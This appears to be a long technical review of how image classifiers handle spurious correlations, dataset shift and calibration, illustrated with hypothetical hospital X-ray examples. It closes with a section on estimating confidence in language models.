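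Every method in the table has higher worst-group accuracy than standard training on every benchmark it was run on. On CelebA, the gain is about 40 points, and average accuracy falls little. Luo and colleagues report that standard training on CelebA reaches 95.5% average accuracy and 44.6% worst-group accuracy, while Group DRO reaches 93.9% and 88.9%. On CivilComments, a large gap remains between average and worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.9% average accuracy and 69.0% worst-group accuracy for Group DRO.

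The size of a gain depends heavily on the baseline. Qiao and colleagues report 74.9% worst-group accuracy for standard training on Waterbirds, so Group DRO improves on it by 17 points. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 62.6%, which makes the gain 28 points. It also reports a higher average accuracy for standard training than Luo and colleagues do, 97.3% against 90.8%. Its average weights each group by its share of the training data, where waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, compared with 11% in the test set.

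Last-layer retraining can also lower worst-group accuracy. In *UNMASK* (2026), it reduced the worst-group accuracy of BERT, a standard language model, from 62.1% to 37.9% on MultiNLI, but made almost no difference for a similar model, RoBERTa. The worst group in that test had only 87 sentence pairs, so the sampling error on a score of 62% is about ten points either way. That is too small to explain a fall of 24 points, but larger than many of the differences between methods in the table above.

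### The need for group labels

Group DRO and reweighting need a group label for every training example. At hospital A, someone would have to suspect that it matters whether an X-ray was taken in bed, then record this for each of 50,000 X-rays. Last-layer retraining needs these labels for only a few hundred held-out images. JTT does not train on group labels, but developers still use them to choose its settings. Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% for JTT on CelebA when the validation set has group labels and 40.6% when it does not, which is worse than standard training.

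Methods that use no group labels have improved. Luo and colleagues clustered similar training images, generated artificial images for the small clusters, and retrained the last layer on a balanced artificial set. They reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Their method relies on the shortcut being visible enough to shape the clusters, which is true of a watery background but might not be true of a subtle difference between scanners.

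Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical, and trained more than 10,000 models. Without any group labels, the methods improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and rare classes, but did not help when some kinds of patient were scarce in the training data or absent from it. Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

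Yang and colleagues also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other measures, such as precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have edema, and the classifier finds 10 of them with 5 false alarms. If the two groups are patients with and without edema, worst-group accuracy is 50% and precision is 67%. With a lower threshold, the classifier might find 18 patients and raise 90 false alarms. Worst-group accuracy rises to 90%, but precision falls to 17%, and radiologists have 108 flagged images to check instead of 15.

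### When the rare group is tiny

The benchmarks contain more rare examples than many hospitals could supply. CelebA, for example, has 1,387 blond men in its training set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran most of their experiments with 800 training images and 200 validation images, including only eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. In one dataset, 98% of the slides with cancer came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy slides from another.

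The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images, in percent. The first three rows use this setup, and the last row uses a real dataset of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size is a misleading clue to its stage of growth.

| Task and shortcut | Before correction | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on tissue slides, hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
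| Blond hair, gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Smiling, strength of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Follicle stage, follicle size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Delzer and Bender corrected networks they had already trained in the standard way. In most cases the network classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly before they retrained its last layer, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little. In the follicle data, where each group had at least 93 training images, the network classified only 81.6% of the balanced set correctly, and retraining helped.

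The setup put both methods at a disadvantage. Developers normally apply Group DRO from the start of training and retrain the last layer on held-out images, which the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender held none back because the data were so scarce, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened last-layer retraining. The experiment is a fair test of what a hospital with eight examples could do, but not of how well the methods can perform under better conditions.

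The tiny validation groups also made it hard to choose between models. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that is right about 38% of such cases gets both images right about one time in seven, so a developer who compares 20 settings will probably find some that look perfect by luck. Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were often a poor guide to which corrected model would do best on the test images.

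Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the best method overall in their study, needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method raised worst-group accuracy to 51.2% on the smiling task but lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2% on a second version of the tissue-slide task. Bender helped develop the method, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method information that the others lacked.

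### When the rare group itself changes

Worst-group accuracy sets a floor on a model's accuracy only if each group stays the same. To test what happens when the rare group changes, Jo and colleagues left blond men with glasses out of the CelebA training data and then tested the models on them. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% for Group DRO, and from 80.7% to 50.3% for last-layer retraining. The drop did not show in Group DRO's average accuracy, which barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%.

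Similar changes to Waterbirds did much less harm. Jo and colleagues used training data in which the only waterbirds on land were waterfowl, such as ducks, and tested on seabirds. Group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly above its 90.6% on the original data. But the original score was too low because the dataset labels some landbirds as waterbirds. Correcting the labels raised the original score to 94.1%, so the change in birds lowered the score by about two points.

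Jo and colleagues propose a version of Group DRO that also accounts for changes within groups. During training, it shifts the network's internal features for each example in the direction that raises the loss most, by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the example's group, so smaller groups get larger shifts. If ε is 1, the limit is 0.13 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the glasses test from 59.8% to 72.1%, still 18 points below its score on the original data.

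A hospital would rarely see a change as extreme as putting glasses on every blond man in the test set, but the experiment shows that a worst-group score may not hold for new patients with the same group label. If all of hospital A's healthy bedside patients were recovering from surgery, the score for that group would be a poor guide to performance on healthy bedside patients who are frail instead.

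### Searching for a hidden subset

The methods so far look for failures in groups that someone has named. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for failures without naming groups in advance. They start from accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. Their method, OODSelect, looks for shifted cases on which the pattern reverses:

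1. Train hundreds or thousands of models of different designs on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test cases.
2. Record which shifted cases each model gets right.
3. Choose a number of cases, S, and search for the S cases on which accuracy correlates most negatively with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives every case a score between 0 and 1 and adjusts the scores gradually, as in training a network, to minimise

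correlation + λ(S − sum of scores)²

The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S, and λ sets how strictly.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on shifted data on average, yet do worse on some of the shifted cases. Suppose models A, B and C score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and get 5, 6 and 7 of ten shifted cases right. On four of those ten cases, they get 3, 2 and 1 right. The totals still rise from A to C because the models get 2, 4 and 6 right on the other six.

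The largest result comes from chest X-rays, where Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four collections to detect any abnormal finding, then tested the models on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. When only a subset of 55,000 images (77%) from the fifth collection was used, the correlation was −0.60.

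The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation below −0.3, the cut-off for a clear reversal.

| Dataset | Models trained | Shifted cases | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
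| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife cameras (Terra Incognita) | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The reversal requires cases that models weaker on familiar data get right and stronger models get wrong, as one would expect if the stronger models rely more on a shortcut. Randomly chosen cases do not show it, because a random 55,000 of the X-rays has nearly the same mix as the full set. Each model's accuracy on them is therefore close to its overall accuracy, and the correlation stays strongly positive. The cases that models most often get wrong do not show the reversal either, because nearly every model fails on them and the correlation is close to zero.

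Unusual-looking cases are also a poor substitute. When Salaudeen and colleagues used CLIP to pick the shifted images that differed most from the training images, the correlation was often positive.

The X-ray result held when Salaudeen and colleagues used rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot distort, and when they searched with one family of network designs and tested on another, although the strength of the correlation changed. Models that had learned from images and captions, with no further training on these tasks, did not show the reversal, and their correlation on the X-ray subset was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because those models had not been trained specifically on either set of X-rays, or may have seen both.

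### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets to compare standard training with methods designed for unfamiliar data. When every method was carefully tuned, standard training did as well as the best of the others. Benchmark results like this had long been puzzling, because if models often rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data, methods that discourage shortcuts should have done better.

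*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., ICLR 2026) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so the paper calls them misspecified, meaning that they do not test what researchers use them to test.

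Suppose hospital B also X-rays its sickest patients in bed, and pneumonia shows in 70 of 100 bedside images and 15 of 100 department images. A model that uses only the view is right on 70 + 85 = 155 of 200 images, or 77.5%, compared with 85% at hospital A. The model seems to transfer well, but only because the shortcut still works. To expose the shortcut, researchers would need to test the model at a hospital where the link between view and disease is broken or reversed. The paper suggests looking for natural events that break such links, like a pandemic.

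One objection is that a pattern that still helps at the new hospital is not spurious there, and a model should use it. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that an average benefit can hide harm to some patients. Both points are right, but they concern different requirements. A benchmark with accuracy on the line may be a reasonable guide if hospital B needs only average accuracy on its present patients, but it can mislead if the classifier must also work for healthy patients X-rayed in bed.

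Researchers also risk choosing benchmarks to fit their conclusion. Keeping only the datasets where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise linearly with in-distribution accuracy would give a good test of whether models rely on shortcuts, but a poor estimate of how often shortcuts cause trouble in ordinary use.

### How much a searched-for subset proves

OODSelect chooses cases based on which models got them right, so its subsets should be interpreted more cautiously than groups defined in advance. Testing on separate models guards against a reversal that depends on the quirks of a few networks, but the test still uses the images that the search selected. A stronger test would define the subset by a visible trait and check the reversal on new patients.

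The 77% also overstates how many patients are affected, because a reversal can persist when a subset gains cases that every model gets right. In the example with ten cases, models A, B and C get 3, 2 and 1 of four cases right. With six more cases that all three get right, they score 9, 8 and 7 out of ten. Accuracy on the larger subset still falls as familiar accuracy rises, but only because of the original four cases. The 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many that all models handle equally well. The correlation also does not measure how much accuracy the better models lose on the subset, which might be one point or twenty.

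Wrong labels could cause part of the reversal. If a task has two possible answers and the label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer counts as wrong. On a set of mislabelled X-rays, a model that is right 70% of the time therefore scores 30%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 10%. The near-zero correlation on the most-missed cases suggests that wrong labels do not explain the whole reversal, but they could still contribute to it in the subset that the search chose.

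Salaudeen and colleagues found that the subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as tubes. One category of conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, appeared in 68% of its X-rays, compared with 61% overall. These differences do not define the subset, since by these figures it contains about 86% of the X-rays with such a condition but also about 63% of those without. When researchers used language models to describe the subsets of everyday photographs, the models produced phrases such as "motion blur", but not reliably.

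The search needs correct labels, so a hospital cannot use it to tell whether a new patient belongs to the subset and should be sent to a radiologist. The hospital can use the result to decide which group to test. If pleural conditions are over-represented in the subset, radiologists can label a few hundred new X-rays from patients who have them and measure the classifier's accuracy on that group.

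## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, such as "pneumonia, 90%". These numbers matter if radiologists at hospital B use them to decide which X-rays to read again. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

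A less accurate classifier can be better calibrated than a more accurate one. For example, a model that classifies 60% of patients correctly and always reports 60% confidence is calibrated, while one that classifies 95% correctly but always reports 99.9% confidence is overconfident.

Calibration also differs from the ability to rank patients, which AUROC measures. In the earlier example, hospital B's paler images halved every score. AUROC stayed at 1, but every patient with edema scored below 0.5.

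A classifier can be calibrated without looking at the image. If 70% of patients are healthy, a classifier that gives every patient a 70% chance of being healthy is perfectly calibrated, because that probability matches the actual rate. But it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses this kind of classifier to argue that calibration measures do not reflect the quality of a model's probabilities. They leave out refinement, or sharpness, which is how well the probabilities separate one case from another. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two weather forecasters. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, and the other gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. If it rains on half of all days, both are calibrated, but the second is more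 refined.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 80 right, then makes 100 at 0.6 confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. Each group contains half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

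Binning can hide errors when overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 50 predictions at 0.81, with 45 right, and 50 at 0.89, with 40 right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although each half is off by 0.09. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this cancellation. Narrower bins reduce it but hold fewer cases, so gaps can arise by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes ten predictions at 0.7, the measured gap in that bin will average about 0.11. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) states that results depend heavily on the number of bins, and that no estimator can reliably recover a squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

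Averaging over patients hides calibration errors in the same way. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence for 100 bedside patients and 100 department patients, and is correct for 60 of the bedside patients and all of the department patients. It is correct for 160 of the 200 patients, so its ECE is 0, but a doctor who trusts the 80% at the bedside will overestimate its 60% accuracy there.

The Brier score does not use bins. For each patient, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), then averages over patients. The classifier that always outputs "70% healthy" gets 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for each healthy patient and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 for each sick one, an average of 0.42. Another classifier might output "90% healthy" for 750 of 1,000 patients, of whom 675 are healthy, and "10% healthy" for the other 250,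 of whom 25 are healthy. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.18. Lower is better, so the score reflects refinement as well as calibration.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard breakdown:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, and is 0.42 here. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate patients with different outcomes, and is 0 for the useless classifier and 0.24 for the better one. Reliability is the calibration error, and is 0 for both. The drawback is that a lower Brier score may come from better accuracy alone, without better calibration. Ovadia and colleagues note that the score is also insensitive to rare events. If 1% of patients have edema, a classifier that gives every patient a 0% chance of edema scores 0.0200, and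 one that gives every patient the correct 1% chance scores 0.0198.

### Methods for correcting confidence

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Training rewards a network for raising the probability of the right class towards 100%, even on images it already classifies correctly. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked an image network, a vision transformer and a language model through training. In all three, expected calibration error (ECE) reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

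Temperature scaling corrects this after training. A network produces a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T first:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

With scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) = 0.94 at T = 1. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top class gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 1.6 + 1) = 0.74. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the T that minimizes the average of −log(probability of the right class) on held-out labelled images.

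Label smoothing makes the training targets less extreme. With C classes and a strength λ, the target for the right class falls from 1 to 1 − λ + λ/C, and each wrong class gets λ/C. For two classes and λ = 0.05, the targets are 0.975 and 0.025, so raising the network's confidence above 97.5% does not lower the training loss. Its benefit varies. In tests by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.092 to 0.040 on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 0.034 to 0.037 on CIFAR-10.

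Entropy regularisation subtracts α times the entropy of the predicted probabilities from the usual training loss, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over the classes. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.50 for 0.8 and 0.2. With two classes and α = 0.1, a common setting, the loss on a single memorised image is lowest at a confidence of 99.995%, so the bonus alone does little to limit confidence. Label smoothing alone at λ = 0.05 puts the lowest loss at 97.5%, and adding the entropy bonus lowers that to about 96%.

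An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks that were trained separately, usually from different random starting points. If three networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble gives 0.76. Its confidence falls when the networks disagree, which is more likely on unfamiliar images. This protection fails if all the networks learned the same shortcut. For example, if they all treat a bedside X-ray as a sign of pneumonia, they will all give a high probability of pneumonia for healthy patients X-rayed in bed.

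### What the 2019 study found under shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested these ideas on images with 16 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used. The table gives ECE across the damaged versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
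|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout at prediction time runs one network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged images, helped on typical damage but much less on severe damage. Ensembles did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not improve calibration, so the ensembles' gain did not come from size alone. When the researchers scrambled some of the input categories in a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling fitted on the old data made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

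These networks date from 2019, and newer ones can behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent models are often underconfident on familiar data and that their ECE can fall under shift. But ECE can fall even when accuracy gets worse. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and 78% confident at hospital A, and both figures are 70% at hospital B. Its confidence now matches its accuracy, but only because accuracy fell more than confidence did. A larger fall in accuracy would make the model overconfident.

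### Eight image tasks with real shifts

Corrupting images with software does not simulate a change of hospital well. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used eight tasks with other kinds of shift and trained 420 models in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, disease or no finding | Stanford | Boston |
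| Diabetic eye disease, five grades | United States | France and India |
| Breast density, four grades | One type of scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |
| Tumour in tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |
| Animals, 182 classes | Some camera locations | Other locations |
| Living things, 17 categories | Some subtypes | Other subtypes |
| Objects, 30 categories | Some subtypes | Other subtypes |
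| Objects, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches |

Among the training methods, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, before any post-training correction. On the two subtype tasks, its ECE was half that of standard training. Neither technique was as consistent alone. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strengths of both techniques in advance for all tasks. This is fair because a developer cannot tune them on data from a hospital where the model has not yet been deployed.

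Once a correction was applied after training, the choice of training method made no consistent difference to calibration, but including some irrelevant pictures in the data used to fit the correction did. These were photographs of textures, equal in number to about 10% of the held-out images, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. Temperature scaling with these pictures gave the most consistent results under shift. It did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifts, which also uses such pictures. Another method, which adjusts the temperature for each image by its distance from the training images, helped on the breast-density task, made little difference on many others and sometimes made results worse.

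Photographs of textures help temperature scaling at a new hospital, even though they contain no information about it, probably because they raise T, which lowers confidence. Suppose a two-class model produces equally extreme scores for every picture and is right about 950 of 1,000 held-out X-rays from hospital A. Without textures, the best-fitting confidence is 95%. With 100 textures, each counting as half right, it is (950 + 50) / 1,100 = 91%. If accuracy at hospital B is 85%, the gap between confidence and accuracy there shrinks from 10 points to 6, but at hospital A it grows from 0 to 4.

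The experiments also showed that on five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data. A hospital that uses the model only where its training images came from should leave the textures out. For a developer selling to unknown hospitals, the textures are an easy precaution against overconfidence, though the right amount depends on the size of a shift that nobody has measured yet.

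Classifiers built on large pretrained image models, such as CLIP, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. In a comparison of models by size, larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, so the gain was attributed to pretraining. Recalibrating the pretrained models with texture images still improved their calibration on shifted data.

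Ensembles of three models also improved calibration under shift, whichever correction was used. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging worked best under shift, while fitting one to the averaged output worked best on familiar data. Adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse. Averaging probably explains both the improvement under shift and the harm from textures. In the example above, the three networks were 98%, 90% and 60% confident in their own answers, an average of 83%, but the ensemble was only 76% confident. Averaging calibrated models therefore tends to produce an underconfident ensemble. This offsets overconfidence under shift, but adding textures lowers the ensemble's confidence further than necessary.

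Roschewitz and colleagues recommend combining pretrained models with an ensemble whose members each have their own temperature. Their evidence supports this as the best starting point for image classifiers, but they rank methods by average error, which does not show how large the error could be at a new hospital.

### Noise inside the network

Noise injection can also improve calibration. Liu (2026), in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise*, multiplies a network's internal values by random factors during training. The factors are positive, average 1 over each image, and are similar at neighbouring places. To make them, Liu draws a smooth random pattern, multiplies it by a strength g, takes the exponential and divides by the average. With g = 0.1, pattern values of −1, 0 and 1 become factors of about 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10. Ordinary dropout instead sets some values to zero, which can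 erase a sign of disease.

Liu trained a ResNet-50 with this noise near its output and tested it on seven of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. ECE fell from 0.105 without noise to 0.056, and accuracy stayed at about 38%. Dropout lowered ECE to 0.084, and additive Gaussian noise with a similar spatial pattern lowered it only to 0.103, so smoothness alone was not enough. With Liu's noise, ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.083 on shot noise but barely changed on one kind of blur. On undamaged images, it fell from 0.030 to 0.020.

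The size of the benefit depends on how developers train the network. In a separate run with a longer training schedule, ECE on undamaged photographs fell only from 0.082 to 0.076. The strength of the noise also matters a great deal. Raising g from 0.10 to 0.18 increased ECE on undamaged photographs from 0.020 to 0.076, which is worse than with no noise. Liu did not compare the noise with temperature scaling or ensembles.

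At g = 0.35, the network was right about only 5% of the damaged images, yet its ECE was 0.043, the lowest in the test, because its confidence had fallen so low that it matched its accuracy. Liu treats this as a breakdown, but a comparison by ECE alone would have ranked this network best.

### Why an old temperature does not fit new data

A temperature corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on the images used to fit it. Suppose a two-class model always scores its chosen class 3 points above the other. At hospital A it is right 88% of the time, so the correct temperature is 1.5, which gives a confidence of 88%. At hospital B the scores are the same, but the model is right only 73% of the time. The correct temperature there is 3, and using 1.5 gives an ECE of 0.15. Hospital C has the same scores as B, but the model is right 88% of the time. Hospitals B and C therefore need different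 temperatures, but the model's output is the same at both.

Better statistics cannot remove the problem, because the correct answers at the new hospital are missing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the shift, nobody can estimate accuracy on new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. The same data can be consistent with different error rates, depending on the kind of shift. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a method that always found the right temperature from these data would also reveal the accuracy, which the proof rules out.

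*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) measured the effect in networks trained to sort photographs into broad categories, such as "dog" or "big cat", and tested on subtypes absent from training. For a ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on new ones, but average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%, and ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217. A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes lowered ECE on the new ones only to 0.178. Across the paper's data sets, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.7 worked best for familiar subtypes and 2 to 3 for new ones. The higher temperatures cut ECE on new subtypes to between 0.02 and 0.05 but raised it to about 0.10 on familiar ones, so no single value suited both. Finding the higher temperatures also required labels for the new subtypes.

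The networks stayed fairly confident on the new subtypes because the new animals and objects looked like ordinary photographs. When Su and colleagues damaged familiar images until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence dropped by 19 points, compared with 11 for the new subtypes. A classifier might therefore become less confident when an X-ray is grainy, but not when a clear X-ray shows an unfamiliar form of pneumonia. ECE on new subtypes also varied widely between categories. It was 0.022 for dogs, which had 117 subtypes in training, and 0.806 for big cats, which had three. Spreading the same number of training images over four subtypes per category instead of one reduced ECE on new subtypes from 0.325 to 0.258, so diverse data helps calibration too, though here only modestly.

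Temperature scaling can also fail when images are visibly degraded. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, fitted temperatures on clear images and tested the models on cloudy ones. ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after.

Developers can sometimes recalibrate a model with old data if they know how the new data differ. If hospital B has the same kinds of patients as hospital A in different proportions, they can reweight hospital A's held-out images to match. For example, if patients over 70 make up 10% of hospital A's images and 40% of hospital B's, each image of a patient over 70 gets a weight of 4 and every other image gets a weight of two thirds. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves that this kind of weighting can restore calibration under covariate shift if the weights are known or can be estimated well, and calls the problem "hopeless"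 if they are unknown and can take any form. Weighting also can't account for a form of disease that hospital A has never seen, because there are no images of it to weight.

When the disease becomes rarer or more common, there may be no temperature that corrects the probabilities. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier needs a correction after such a change. Suppose half of hospital A's patients have pneumonia but only 10% of hospital B's do, and the disease looks the same at both. An X-ray that correctly gets an 80% probability of pneumonia at hospital A should get 31% at hospital B, and one that gets 20% should get 3%. Both probabilities have to fall, but a higher temperature would raise the 20% and a lower one would raise the 80%.

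Hospital B can refit the confidence scores with its own labelled X-rays. A temperature is a single number, so fitting it takes far fewer labels than retraining, but with 400 images and an accuracy near 85%, the measured accuracy is still uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way. Refitting also does little if the model's confidence no longer reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, a temperature does not change the order of the confidence scores, and with more classes it can change the order, but not according to which answers are wrong. In the ImageNet test by Su and colleagues, the AUROC of confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.931 on familiar subtypes to 0.783 on new ones.

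## Confidence and guessing in language models

An image classifier gives every class a probability, which can be used directly as its confidence. A language model, which is trained to continue text, can word the same answer in many ways, and its output doesn't include a probability that the answer is true. Developers must choose how to estimate its confidence, and each method measures something different.

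### Three ways to get a confidence

Developers can estimate a language model's confidence from its token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, developers compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a free answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The result measures how likely the model is to write those exact words. Suppose a doctor at hospital B asks for a drug's maximum daily dose, and the model would write "4 g" 50% of the time, "4 grams" 30% and "four grams" 15%. The most likely wording has a probability of only 50%, although the model would give the same dose at least 95% of the time. Token probabilities can also be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language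 Models* that a model that reasons in writing and concludes that the answer is C will then give "C" a very high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The response reflects how the model has learned to write about certainty, partly by imitating people. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the percentages that ordinary chat models gave were multiples of five. In a hybrid method, P(True), developers ask the model whether an answer is true and read the probability it assigns to the token "true".

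The third way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and see how often the answers agree. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups answers that mean the same thing and uses each group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers give a dose of 4 g, the confidence is 0.7. Grouping prevents differences in wording from lowering the confidence, but the method takes several runs and measures consistency rather than correctness. A model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it ten times and get a confidence of 1.0.

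A model's confidence can look calibrated even if it barely changes when the answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. The methods included token probabilities, stated confidence and small classifiers that read a model's internal values, but not agreement between sampled answers. For each question, they sampled ten answers and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On one question set, the gap was 0.25 for P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is true, and 0.07 for stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

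Their simulation shows why the usual scores don't detect this. A method that used only the difficulty of each question, and ignored the answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence scores could help hospital B decide which questions to send to a pharmacist, but they could not help a doctor choose between two doses that the model suggested for the same patient.

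Confidence may also fail to keep up when developers update a model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. On quiz questions, measuring confidence by agreement between answers gave one model an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.890 for a method trained on those same versions. On questions that one version got right and another got wrong, the scores fell to 0.760 and 0.825. Much of the overall performance therefore came from questions that were easy or hard for every version. After an update, it is worth checking confidence separately on questions where the model's answers have changed.

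### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked for a probability with each answer. They registered their plan in advance, which left less room to pick favourable analyses afterwards. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they were right 59% of the time. On science and reading questions, which they answered well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

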